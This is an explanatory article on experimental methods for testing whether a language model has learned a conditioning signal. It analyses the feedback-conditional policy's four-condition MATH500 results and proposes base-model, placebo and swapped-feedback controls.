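# Testing whether a language model has learned a conditioning signal

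## What a conditioning signal is and how a model is trained on one

A conditioning signal is an extra input, given to a language model along with a question, that should determine what kind of answer the model produces. It can be a label such as "high quality", a switch between quick and careful reasoning, or a comment such as "correct but too long". Developers train models on such signals so that one model can serve several purposes. This training also lets them keep poor examples in the data, since the signal marks them as poor.

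The developer wants the signal, c, to govern the model's answer, o, to a question, x. A tester can hold x fixed, change only c and observe o. Each setting of c in such a test is a *condition*, and *controllability* is the degree to which behaviour changes as intended when only the signal changes. This test is hard to interpret because a language model reacts to almost any change in its input, whether or not anyone trained it on that input.

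### Language models and conditional probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Strictly, a model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer o gives P(o | x), the probability of the whole answer given the starting context x. A conditioning signal c is more context, so the probability of the answer becomes P(o | x, c).

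Models learn these probabilities in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues text, which may well continue a question with another question. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. If that dataset pairs instructions with good responses, the result is an instruction-tuned model, which usually answers the question. Here, *base model* means the model before any training on the conditioning signal, whether or not it had already been fine-tuned.

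### Kinds of signal

Signals differ mostly in how much they can express. A quality label is one of a few grades. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of training documents. A target score is a number the answer should reach on some scale. A mode switch selects a way of working. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss models take a low, medium or high reasoning level from a keyword in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes flags that turn extended thinking on and off. Verbal feedback is the most open-ended signal, because it can be any comment a reader might make about an answer.

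The training method is older than most of these uses. CTRL, a 2019 language model, had control codes that steered its output. Around the same time, researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) tried training a system to produce the behaviour that goes with a given reward, then asked it for a high one. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" token in front of the sentence according to its score. Their small model (124 million parameters) therefore still learned from the offensive text. When they supplied the "good" token at generation time, the output's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. This comparison between two models doesn't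 show how the "bad" token would have affected the first model's output.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) replaced arbitrary tokens with readable phrases. Its method, ALT, samples answers from a model, attaches feedback to each answer, trains the model with the feedback in front of the prompt, and repeats the cycle. On toxicity, five preset phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" worked better than five meaningless tokens standing for the same grades. The worst score in 25 samples averaged 0.082 with phrases and 0.148 with tokens. When GPT-3.5-Turbo instead wrote unrestricted comments on summaries, the model performed about the same after six rounds of training as it had at the start. The researchers suspect the comments were the cause, since GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same summary.

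*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and sorts methods by when language enters: when someone defines the task, while the model is answering, or during training. The training methods range from those that keep the whole comment, such as feedback conditioning, to those that reduce it to a single preference between two answers. Tayal and colleagues see a risk that a model trained with feedback conditioning may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong, and they note that the field has no formal guarantees about when verbal feedback helps. For now, then, researchers have to test by experiment whether a particular model has learned its signal.

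### The feedback-conditional policy

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best worked-out case of training on free-form comments, the feedback-conditional policy (FCP). In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects actions, which here is a language model selecting answers. An FCP takes a question and a comment and produces an answer that would receive that comment.

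Normally a critique follows an answer and leads to a revision. Tayal and colleagues describe the training examples of this whole family as a question, a critique of a first answer, and a revised answer. Luo and colleagues instead pair the comment with the answer that provoked it. At test time the comment comes first and describes an answer that does not exist yet. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that an FCP uses feedback as a goal, whereas other methods use it as a state, meaning information about how the current attempt is going. In some other methods, such as those in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, the model has text feedback during training but none at test time, so a tester has no signal to vary.

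For mathematics, the training of the FCP ran as follows.

1. Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-base, a pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters, and sampled eight answers to each problem in a large mathematics collection.
2. They dropped every problem on which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. From each remaining problem they kept one correct and one incorrect answer.
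3. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model standing in for human reviewers, commented on each answer. It had the correct final result for comparison. Its instructions called for a short summary in general terms, with nothing about where the answer went wrong.
4. The comment went in front of the question, between two special markers, and the answer followed.
5. The researchers then trained the model by maximum likelihood: they adjusted its parameters to make each recorded answer as probable as possible, given the comment and the question before it.

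The third step matters for later testing because the comments name general qualities rather than particular mistakes, so a tester can put the same comment in front of any problem.

Maximum likelihood is the ordinary objective of language-model training. In symbols, it maximises the average of log P(o | x, c) over the recorded triples of question, comment and answer. Good and bad answers enter this average in exactly the same way, and only the comment tells them apart. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result approaches a definite target:

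P(o | x, c) ∝ P_ref(o | x) × P_env(c | x, o)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P_ref(o | x) is the probability that the reference model, here the base model, gives answer o. P_env(c | x, o) is the probability that the environment, here GPT-5-nano, responds to that answer with comment c. The formula is Bayes' rule. It starts from the base model's probabilities and shifts weight towards the answers that are more likely to receive comment c.

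Take a problem with three possible answers and two possible comments, with invented numbers throughout.

| Possible answer | Base model | Chance of "correct and concise" | Product | Share under that comment | Chance of "wrong and disorganised" | Product | Share under that comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| Correct, with program code | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 19% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 7.5% |
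| Wrong, with program code | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 90% |

Of 1,000 answers from the base model, 200 are correct and short, 300 are correct and contain code, and 500 are wrong. The comment "correct and concise" appears on 120 of the first group, 30 of the second and 10 of the third, so 75% of the 160 answers with this comment are correct and short. A model that reproduces these frequencies is right 94% of the time under this favourable comment and 10% of the time under the unfavourable one, compared with 50% for the base model.

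According to the formula, if GPT-5-nano were equally likely to make a comment about every answer, P_env would cancel out and the comment would change nothing. More generally, the less a comment depends on the answer, the less there is to learn from it, which fits the suspicion of Abadal Lloret and colleagues about contradictory feedback. An answer that the base model never gives has probability zero under every comment, so in theory feedback can change how often the model gives its existing answers but cannot add new ones. Feedback can also change how common an attribute is when no comment mentions it. In the table, 80% of the base model's answers contain code, compared with 25% under "correct and concise" and 97.5% under "wrong and disorganised". These shares differ only because code and errors happen to go together in this example.

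The actual procedure departs from the idealized formula in at least two ways. One is that keeping one correct and one incorrect answer per problem changes the formula's first factor, since a problem that the base model solves once in eight attempts still contributes one right and one wrong answer. The comments in the training data therefore contain a great deal of information about correctness in particular. The other is that two answers per problem are far too few to show the frequencies in the table. The model has to generalize from similar comments on other problems, and the objective doesn't determine which similarities it uses.

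Maximum likelihood training needs only examples of comments, which are easy to collect. Luo and colleagues show that the target distribution for a positive comment also solves a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the logarithm of P_env and a penalty keeps the model close to the base model. But using that reward directly would require the exact probability that, for example, a human reader would make a given comment, and nobody can compute that.

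A second, online stage starts from the trained FCP. The model answers new problems, each preceded by a positive comment. GPT-5-nano then comments on those answers, and the researchers train the model on the new pairs of comments and answers with the same objective. Repeated rounds raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.8% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% achieved by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano.

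Luo and colleagues point out that the comment depends on the answer during training, whereas at test time the user chooses the comment freely and the answer should depend on it. This freedom makes a controlled experiment possible. It also allows a tester to pair a question with a comment that no answer to it would ever have received, and the formula gives no prediction for such pairs.

### Three claims about a conditioned model

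When researchers report that a model has learned its signal, they may be making any of three claims, and these need different evidence.

The weakest is that **behaviour differs between conditions**. Random sampling alone will almost always make two sets of answers to the same questions differ, so the tester has to show a difference larger than chance would produce. Even then, the difference might be unrelated to the signal's meaning.

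A stronger claim is that **behaviour differs in the intended way**. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with company data, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 at low reasoning effort and 51.8 at extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 at low to 26.9 at medium, then slipped to 26.2 at high. Whether that drop means the effort setting failed depends on what the setting is supposed to control. The gpt-oss model card, for example, states only that a higher level makes the model's reasoning longer on average. If that is the intended effect, a slightly lower score is not a failure, and the tester should have measured length. Testers have to decide which attribute should change, and in which direction, before they look at the results.

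The third claim is that **training on the signal causes the model's response to it**. A model never trained on the signal may still respond to it, because the signal is text and the model has been trained on a great deal of other text. To check for this, Cui and colleagues tested their ordinary model with the same prefixes as the conditioned one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the ordinary model scored 37.2 when the available prefixes were quality labels and 46.0 when they were written critiques describing high-quality output. A model trained on critiques scored 54.9. About half of the 17.7-point gap between the lowest and highest scores therefore came from the wording of the prompt. In separate runs on mathematics and code, the conditioned model did about as well as the ordinary one when it had no prefix at test time, which suggests that the remaining gain depended on the signal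 as well as on the training.

These scores measure how well a model can do with a helpful prefix, and an FCP has to pass the same check with an unfavourable one. Because Qwen2.5-7B-base continues text, it might write a worse solution to a mathematics problem if the words "incoherent and incomplete" come before it, even without any feedback training.

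## The four-condition test of a feedback-conditioned model

Luo and colleagues put an unfavourable comment in front of mathematics problems as one of four conditions in a test of their FCP. They wanted to find out whether the FCP had learned the comment as a signal and, if so, whether they could train on bad answers without making the model's best answers worse. They compared the FCP with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. They did not report the same test for Qwen2.5-7B-base, the model they had started from.

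### Design and results

The test uses MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems. For each condition, the researchers took one of the comments GPT-5-nano had written for the training data and put it in front of the problems. The FCP received the comment between its two special markers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received it after the words "Your answer should be expected to get the following critique".

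Accuracy is the share of problems with the right final answer, and the code ratio is the share of responses that contain program code. Response length is an average, presumably in tokens, though the paper gives no unit.

| Condition | Words from the comment | Accuracy: FCP | Accuracy: Instruct | Code ratio: FCP | Code ratio: Instruct | Length: FCP | Length: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
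| Fully positive | "concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion" | 68.5% | 76.2% | 22.7% | 0% | 605 | 632 |
| Fully negative | "Incoherent and incomplete" | 17.1% | 77.4% | 55.6% | 0% | 1,442 | 650 |
| Neutral | "Correct and readable overall, but the solution is verbose" | 61.1% | 77.5% | 46.3% | 0% | 722 | 638 |
| Has-code | "slightly verbose with superfluous code" | 53.9% | 76.6% | 74.3% | 0% | 659 | 661 |

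The FCP solved about 343 of the 500 problems under the fully positive comment and about 86 under the fully negative one. At least 257 problems therefore went from right to wrong when only the comment changed.

Under the paper's general evaluation protocol, the software always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling. The accuracy figures are therefore counts of solved problems, not estimates of the probabilities in the formula for the FCP's target. If a comment lowers the chance of a correct solution from 55% to 45%, this method could turn a solved problem into a failed one, so many modest shifts in probability could produce a large gap in accuracy. The protocol averages four runs, but the paper gives no error bars for the test.

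The label "neutral" is a little misleading, because that comment calls the answer correct but criticizes its length. All four conditions include a comment. Luo and colleagues suggest using an empty comment as a neutral condition in future work.

### The argument and its premises

Luo and colleagues conclude that the FCP "internalizes the control signal" and that training on bad answers does not limit its accuracy under favourable comments. Their argument can be reduced to five premises.

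1. **The comment changes accuracy.** The supporting cells are the FCP's 68.5% and 17.1%. This premise has the best support of the five, since the model and the problems stayed the same.
2. **An unfavourable comment produces poor answers on request.** Here the researchers compare the 17.1% with the base model's 63.8%, which comes from their main results. The comment calls the answer incoherent, incomplete and disorganised, but it never calls it wrong. The model may have learned from the training data that such comments usually accompany wrong answers.
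3. **A favourable comment still produces good answers.** The only cell that bears on this is the 68.5%, and whether it counts as good depends on the comparison.
4. **Other attributes also follow the comment.** Average length rises from 605 under the fully positive comment, which praises concise reasoning, to 722 under the neutral one, which describes a verbose solution. The code ratio rises from 22.7% to 74.3% when the comment mentions code, although it is also well above 22.7% under the two other comments, which don't.
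5. **A model without this training does not respond.** All twelve Instruct cells support this. Accuracy stays between 76.2% and 77.5%, length stays between 632 and 661, and no response contains code. Luo and colleagues explain the lack of variation by saying that Instruct trained only on verified good answers. The test can't confirm that explanation, because the two models differ in other ways too.

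From these premises they infer that the FCP has learned to match comments with distinct kinds of behaviour, and that developers can therefore train on varied data without filtering it by hand. They call the drop in accuracy under the neutral comment slight and say it reflects a trade-off with length. They don't discuss the larger drop, to 53.9%, under the has-code comment, even though that comment begins with "Correct".

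### The accuracy gap above and below the base model

The FCP scored 51.4 points higher with the fully positive comment than with the fully negative one. The base model scored 63.8% without any comment. The fully positive comment put the FCP 4.7 points above that score and the fully negative comment put it 46.7 points below, so about nine tenths of the gap lies below the base model's score. The FCP also scored lower than the base model with the neutral and has-code comments, by 2.7 and 9.9 points, so only one of the four comments gave a better result than the base model's.

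Showing that a model can be made worse and showing that it can be made better are separate findings because they require different abilities. A model can get a mathematics problem wrong by rambling, losing track of the question or stopping early, even if it can't tell a sound solution from an unsound one. To raise its accuracy, it has to produce right answers to problems that it would otherwise have failed. Under the FCP formula, those answers must be ones that the base model already gives some of the time.

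In theory, conditioning on feedback could improve accuracy substantially. Luo and colleagues consider a special case where the environment gives a favourable comment to every correct answer and to no wrong one, so P_env(c | x, o) is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these values and rescaling puts all the probability on correct answers. A model that matched this target would always be right on any problem the base model can sometimes solve. Conditioning instead on a comment that every wrong answer and no correct answer receives would give an accuracy of zero.

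The FCP came much closer to the ideal for bad answers than to the ideal for good ones. It covered 73% of the distance from 63.8% down to zero, and 13% of the distance up to 100%. No real model would reach the upper ideal, though, because the base model never solves some problems and GPT-5-nano also comments on qualities other than correctness.

The whole gap is also better evidence of control than either of its parts. The 51.4 points separate two scores from the same model, so the change of comment is the natural explanation. The 4.7 points and the 46.7 points each compare the FCP with the base model, which had neither the extra training nor a comment. The extra training alone might account for the 4.7-point gain, since another model in the paper, which Luo and colleagues trained on correct answers without comments, gained 5.4 points. The FCP's score without an informative comment would be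 a better midpoint, but the paper doesn't include one. It also gives no code ratio or response length for the base model, so a reader can't tell whether the fully positive comment made code rarer than usual, the has-code comment made it more common, or both.

The upper part of the gap matters more to someone who wants to use the model. Luo and colleagues remark that asking for poor responses is "rarely useful". The lower part is still informative about the training, because it shows that the model gives many more wrong answers under one kind of comment than under another.

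### Whether bad training answers limit good performance

Luo and colleagues argue that negative examples do not "cap" performance, because the FCP still reaches 68.5% under a favourable comment. That score is above the base model's, but testing for a cap requires a comparison with similar training that left out the bad answers. A model could improve on its starting point and still score lower than it would have without those answers.

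The right comparison depends on whether the test used the offline FCP model, trained once on a fixed dataset, or the model after the additional online stage. The paper doesn't specify which, but the scores suggest it was the offline model. In the main results, the offline model scored 68.7% on MATH500 with a favourable comment drawn at random for each problem, which differs from the 68.5% in the four-condition test by one problem in 500. After the online stage, the model scored 76.5%.

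The closest comparison in the paper is therefore rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), also in its offline form. RFT samples answers from the base model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest, with no comments. This is the model that gained 5.4 points.

| Benchmark | Base model | RFT | Offline FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.8% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 13.3% | 7.5% |
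| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Minerva-Math | 28.3% | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.6% | 33.8% | 32.4% |
| Average of the five | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.8% |

The FCP was half a point behind RFT on MATH500, which is two or three problems. On the five-benchmark average it was 1.6 points behind, and it gained only about half as much over the base model as RFT did. Most of the difference in the average comes from AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, where RFT led by fewer than two problems. Still, RFT was level on AIME 2025 and ahead on the other four benchmarks. It was also ahead on all three general reasoning benchmarks, for which the researchers trained separate models on other data. The averages there were 44.6% for RFT, 43.5% for the FCP and 38.7% for the base model.

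Luo and colleagues expected this. They write that the FCP learns from every answer-comment pair and so "inevitably absorbs noise", while RFT benefits from careful filtering. By that explanation, the bad answers could do a little harm. The results rule out a large cap on MATH500, but not a small one.

RFT is an imperfect comparison because it removes the comments along with the bad answers. A cleaner experiment would train an FCP on correct answers only, keep their comments, and test it with the same favourable comment. Training another model on both right and wrong answers without comments would help show how much damage the comments prevent. The paper reports neither experiment. It does show that the choice of method matters when the comments are this coarse. With critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to write the comment for a given answer, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 27.0%.

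Researchers might also hope for more than the absence of a cap, since wrong answers could be useful in themselves. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* notes that rejection sampling learns nothing from wrong answers. In its experiments on logic puzzles and mathematics, rejection sampling did worse than methods that score each answer against an average and so also learn from wrong answers. The offline FCP has no comparable advantage over RFT.

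The online stage removes the shortfall, with the FCP averaging 38.7% afterward, compared with 37.1% for RFT followed by GRPO. This suggests that the bad answers did no lasting harm, but the online stage adds so much new data that it is hard to trace the final score back to the offline examples. GRPO did slightly better when it started from the base model than from the stronger RFT model.

The practical conclusion about filtering also goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The researchers used known correct answers both to select the training examples and to inform GPT-5-nano's comments. A developer with unsorted user comments would have neither advantage.

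### What happened after the paper

If the test used the offline model, the paper's evidence of control and its best accuracy come from different models. It is unclear whether the online model would still drop to 17.1% under the fully negative comment. As the model's answers improve during the online stage, fewer should receive unfavourable comments, leaving it with fewer such examples to learn from.

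Control over length might change too. Luo and colleagues found that when they included requests for conciseness in the online stage, answers became shorter and training became unstable. When they removed length-related comments from the pool, answers grew steadily longer. The fully positive comment in the four-condition test praises concise reasoning, which is the kind of comment a filter for length-related comments would remove.

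Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test. As of February 2026, Luo and colleagues had posted only one version of the paper, dated 26 September 2025. In April 2026, Luo still listed it as a preprint on a personal website and noted that several recent studies of self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs) had discussed it. One later self-distillation paper, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, cites the FCP but doesn't include it among the methods it compares.

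The official code is public in sail-sg's repository *FCP (Feedback Conditional Policy)* (2025). Its instructions cover the offline and online training but not the four-condition test. Another group could still repeat the basic test, because the researchers released trained models in January 2026 and the paper includes the full text of all four comments. Each run would require generating 2,000 answers per model.

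## Comparison models and placebo signals

Repeating the four-condition test would show whether the FCP's 51.4-point accuracy gap is stable, but not what causes it. Learning which comments go with which answers is only one possible cause. The words of the comments may have affected the model before training, or any added text may change its answers. The training may also have changed the model in ways that don't depend on the comments. Each alternative needs a different control.

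| Alternative cause | Control | Expected result if this cause is the whole explanation | Expected result if the model learned the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words already had an effect | Give the base model the same comments | The base model shows the same gap | The base model shows a much smaller gap |
| Any added text has an effect | Replace the comment with a placebo signal of the same form and length | The placebo changes behaviour as much as the real comment | The real comment has an effect that the placebo lacks |
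| Training changed the model, but not through the signal | Retrain with the comments on the correct and incorrect answers swapped | The gap stays the same | The gap reverses |

### The base model with the same comments

For the FCP, this control is the four-condition test run on Qwen2.5-7B-base. The base model hasn't learned what the special markers around the comment mean and may ignore the text between them, so a tester should also give it the comment in a plain sentence.

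Wording can have a large effect without any special training, as it did in the programming experiment by Cui and colleagues. To separate that effect from the effect of feedback training, let Y(M, c) be the accuracy of model M under comment c, with c⁺ for the fully positive comment and c⁻ for the fully negative one. The difference-in-differences is

DiD = [Y(FCP, c⁺) − Y(FCP, c⁻)] − [Y(base, c⁺) − Y(base, c⁻)]

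The trained model scores 51.4 points higher under the positive comment than under the negative one. Nobody has published the same difference for the base model. If the base model scored, say, 62% under the positive comment and 42% under the negative one, the wording alone would account for 20 of the 51.4 points and training for the other 31.4. The same calculation works for the code ratio or response length.

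This calculation assumes that an FCP that learned nothing about the comments would have kept the base model's gap. That may be wrong if the two models differ a lot in overall accuracy, because a model that solves 30% of the problems can't lose more than 30 points. Reporting both brackets as well as their difference is safer.

The RFT model, whose training included no comments, would make a useful second comparison. If it also became less accurate after an unfavourable comment, and the base model didn't, ordinary fine-tuning could have created some of the sensitivity. A specialist model, trained only on data from one condition, would show how strong the behaviour in that condition could be.

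### Problems with the Instruct comparison

Luo and colleagues compared the FCP with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of the base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gap between the same two comments was −1.2 points, which gives a difference-in-differences of 52.6 points, slightly more than the FCP's own gap. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training, because the two models also differ in other ways.

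Instruction tuning may have taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve a problem correctly even when the prompt predicts a bad answer. The base model might still be sensitive to the same words, in which case the comparison would overstate what feedback training added.

The two models also received the comments in different forms. The FCP received its familiar markers, while Instruct received a sentence about which critique to expect. That sentence is not clearly a request for an answer that deserves the critique. A model could just as well treat "incoherent and incomplete" as a warning about faults to avoid.

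A difference in the prompt template can produce an apparent effect by itself. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a small French-only language model that appeared to gain 5 to 9 points on three English tasks when a list of French–English vocabulary came before each question. But the prompts with the list used a French answer template, and those without it used an English one. When both sets of prompts used the French template, the gain was only about 2 points.

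A better design would test the FCP, the base model and Instruct with the comment both inside the markers and in an ordinary sentence. If the FCP still responded to the comment in an ordinary sentence, its behaviour would not depend on the markers. If the base model responded to either form, the words would have had some effect before training. The published Instruct results show only that these comments, in that sentence, fail to disrupt at least one model of this size and family.

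### Choosing a placebo

In the French experiment, holding the template constant did not show how the vocabulary list affected the score, so the researchers replaced the list with unrelated statements. The real list raised the average score by 2.33 points over no list, the unrelated statements by 2.60, and a list of tautologies by 1.60. Compared with the unrelated statements, the translations therefore had an effect of 2.33 − 2.60 = −0.27 points, so they did not help.

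A placebo for the FCP should sit between the same markers and look like a reviewer's remark. One candidate is "Received on Tuesday; filed under general; reference number pending", which has nine words, as do the fully positive and fully negative comments. Since those two comments have the same word count, added length is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The placebo would mainly supply the missing midpoint, showing how much the favourable comment raises accuracy and how much the unfavourable one lowers it.

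A single placebo may not be neutral, though. In the FCP's training data, the space between the markers always held an assessment of an answer, so a remark about filing or an empty comment would be unusual and could disturb the model's output. If several placebos and an empty comment gave similar scores, the midpoint would be more credible. To claim that a placebo has no effect, a tester needs an equivalence test, because failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that there is none.

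Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Prompts* that text unrelated to a task can greatly affect a model's performance on it. They had a language model write system prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and filtered out any that used vocabulary related to the task. They then kept the prompts that gave the best scores, generated variations of them and repeated the process. With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 46% on MATH500, compared with 34% for the best of seven general-purpose prompting methods. However, a Llama model scored about 21% with the prompts and 26% with the best general-purpose method.

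A search selected these prompts for their high scores, so a randomly chosen irrelevant remark would probably have a smaller effect. They still show that text with no obvious connection to the task can affect scores. Researchers can account for this by writing several placebos before seeing any results and reporting the range of scores they produce.

### Matched text in agent histories

Two studies of AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action and read the result, use matched text to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of adding text. The feedback in these studies describes an earlier attempt, unlike an FCP comment, but both kinds of feedback need the same kind of control.

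*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions. When failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history, it succeeded 6.7% of the time. Hard tasks could explain this pattern, since they lead to both more errors and less success.

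The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and continued each from the same state, with the same number of actions left, but with different histories. They inserted failed actions that had left the simulated household unchanged, and their error messages, into some histories. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns, matched in token count, into others. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, relative to an unmodified history.

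| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Failure turns | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Failure turns lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of equal length. With three turns, neutral text alone produced about two thirds of the drop, so without the placebo the effect of the failure content would have appeared about three times as large. The drop from neutral text also grew with each added turn, while the extra drop from failure content did not grow steadily.

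Wang and colleagues repeated the insertions at the 25% point three times and got nearly the same averages. They used the same tasks each time, so the repeats give little evidence of how much the effect would vary on other tasks. They also found that deleting two failure turns raised success by 13.6 to 20.0 points. But this also shortened the history, and they didn't delete a matched set of neutral turns to separate the two effects.

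*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether a record of a failed action makes a model less likely to repeat it. It used six small instruction-tuned models, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and a fixed set of incorrect tool calls (commands for a program to carry out). Gumaan put the same call into the transcript with an error message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement such as "Call recorded." A baseline transcript left the call out.

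If L is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the call again, the effect of recording the failure splits into two parts:

L(failure) − L(no call) = [L(neutral) − L(no call)] + [L(failure) − L(neutral)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the transcript at all, and the second is the effect of marking it as a failure. Gumaan measured both in nats, which are natural-logarithm units; each extra nat makes the call about 2.7 times as likely. On simulated office tasks, recording a failure made the call *more* likely by an average of 17.4 nats. The presence of the call accounted for 14.5 nats (83%), and the error message added another 2.8, although it should have made the call less likely. In program repair, error messages did make repetition slightly less likely, but having the failed program in the transcript had a far larger effect.

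Error messages are longer than "Call recorded.", so Gumaan also tried a neutral message padded to the same length. The contribution of the failure content fell from 2.84 to 2.43 nats, a reduction of only about a seventh, but Gumaan concludes that most of the original figure came from position in the text. The two versions also have different totals, 17.3 and 19.1 nats, although the formula should give the same total for the same models and calls. They probably cover different models or calls, so the comparison is rough.

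Another placebo recorded a different call as the failed one, which made the original call 13.7 nats less likely than it was with the standard transcript. However, the substitute was another faulty version of the same correct call and shared most of its tokens, so Gumaan treats 13.7 nats as a minimum for the effect of the exact call. A placebo for an FCP comment would have a similar weakness if it reused words such as "concise" or "code", because it would still contain part of the real signal.

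Gumaan's results may not carry over to large models. Within each model family, the larger version was less prone to repeat the failed call, and the experiment included no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

### Swapping the feedback

Placebos and base models can't show whether the pairing of comments with answers mattered during training, which is a concern because training can improve accuracy even when its signal carries no useful information.

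One example uses the same benchmark as the FCP test and a closely related model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correctness. Researchers disagree about the reason. The training algorithm may amplify the model's existing habit of code-style reasoning, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH500. A third proposal is that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

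Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, replaced each mathematics problem in training with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded answers at random. The best of 32 runs on an OLMo-2 model raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B.

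Similar results exist for training on text. In *Shuffled OPSD*, Zheng and Dou (2026) trained models to imitate a copy of themselves that could see a worked solution. This raised average accuracy on three competition benchmarks by 2.0 points at one model size and by 2.4 to 3.5 points at the other two. Giving the copy a worked example from an unrelated problem instead changed the result by at most 0.55 points. The example did not need to match the problem, but it had some influence, since scrambling its words lowered accuracy in a related experiment.

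These are gains over the starting model, so they are mostly relevant to the 4.7 points by which the FCP beat its base model under the favourable comment. A general improvement would raise accuracy under every comment and have little effect on the gap between them. Training could produce the 51.4-point gap without the pairing only if it made the model more sensitive to comments in general. This could happen if training on wrong answers made incoherent solutions easier to produce, and the word "incoherent" was then enough to trigger one.

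The FCP's paired training data is well suited to testing this. A researcher could swap the comments on each problem's correct and incorrect answers, then train a new model with the same questions, answers and settings. Under the FCP formula, the new model should give mostly wrong answers after favourable comments and mostly right ones after unfavourable comments. If it were instead still more accurate after favourable comments, by the same margin as the original model, then the pairing of comments with answers did not cause that difference.

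The outcome could well fall between these extremes. Suppose S is the part of the gap that doesn't depend on the pairing and P is the part that does. The gap is S + P = 51.4 points after the original training and S − P after the swapped training. If the swapped model had a gap of −40 points, S would be 5.7 points and P would be 45.7.

This arithmetic assumes that the two pairings are equally easy to learn. They may not be, because pretraining has probably already linked phrases such as "correct conclusion" with sound reasoning. A third training run, with the comments swapped on a random half of the problems, could help. Favourable comments would then go with right and wrong answers about equally often, so any remaining gap would be an estimate of S.

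Swapping the comments on a problem's two answers reverses only what differs between those answers. If both answers contain code and both comments mention it, each answer still has a comment that mentions code after the swap. To test whether the FCP learned the has-code comment from its training pairs, a researcher would have to shuffle comments between problems. Luo and colleagues varied the feedback style, batch size and dataset in their additional experiments, but they kept each comment with the answer that had prompted it.

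### Conditionalization

A model that learns from its training pairs may still tie its behaviour to a familiar pattern in the prompt, regardless of what the pattern means. The clearest evidence comes from work on inoculation prompting, a way to fine-tune a model on data that would teach it both a wanted and an unwanted trait. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, so that the model will show the trait mainly when it sees the instruction. The developer then leaves the instruction out at test time.

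Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suspected that part of the benefit of inoculation prompting came from having any fixed text in the training prompts. They call this effect conditionalization, where a behaviour after training is much stronger with a particular pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. To test this, they trained some models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus or a perfume designer's persona, and tested them without those prompts. They also checked that these prompts didn't bring out the traits before training.

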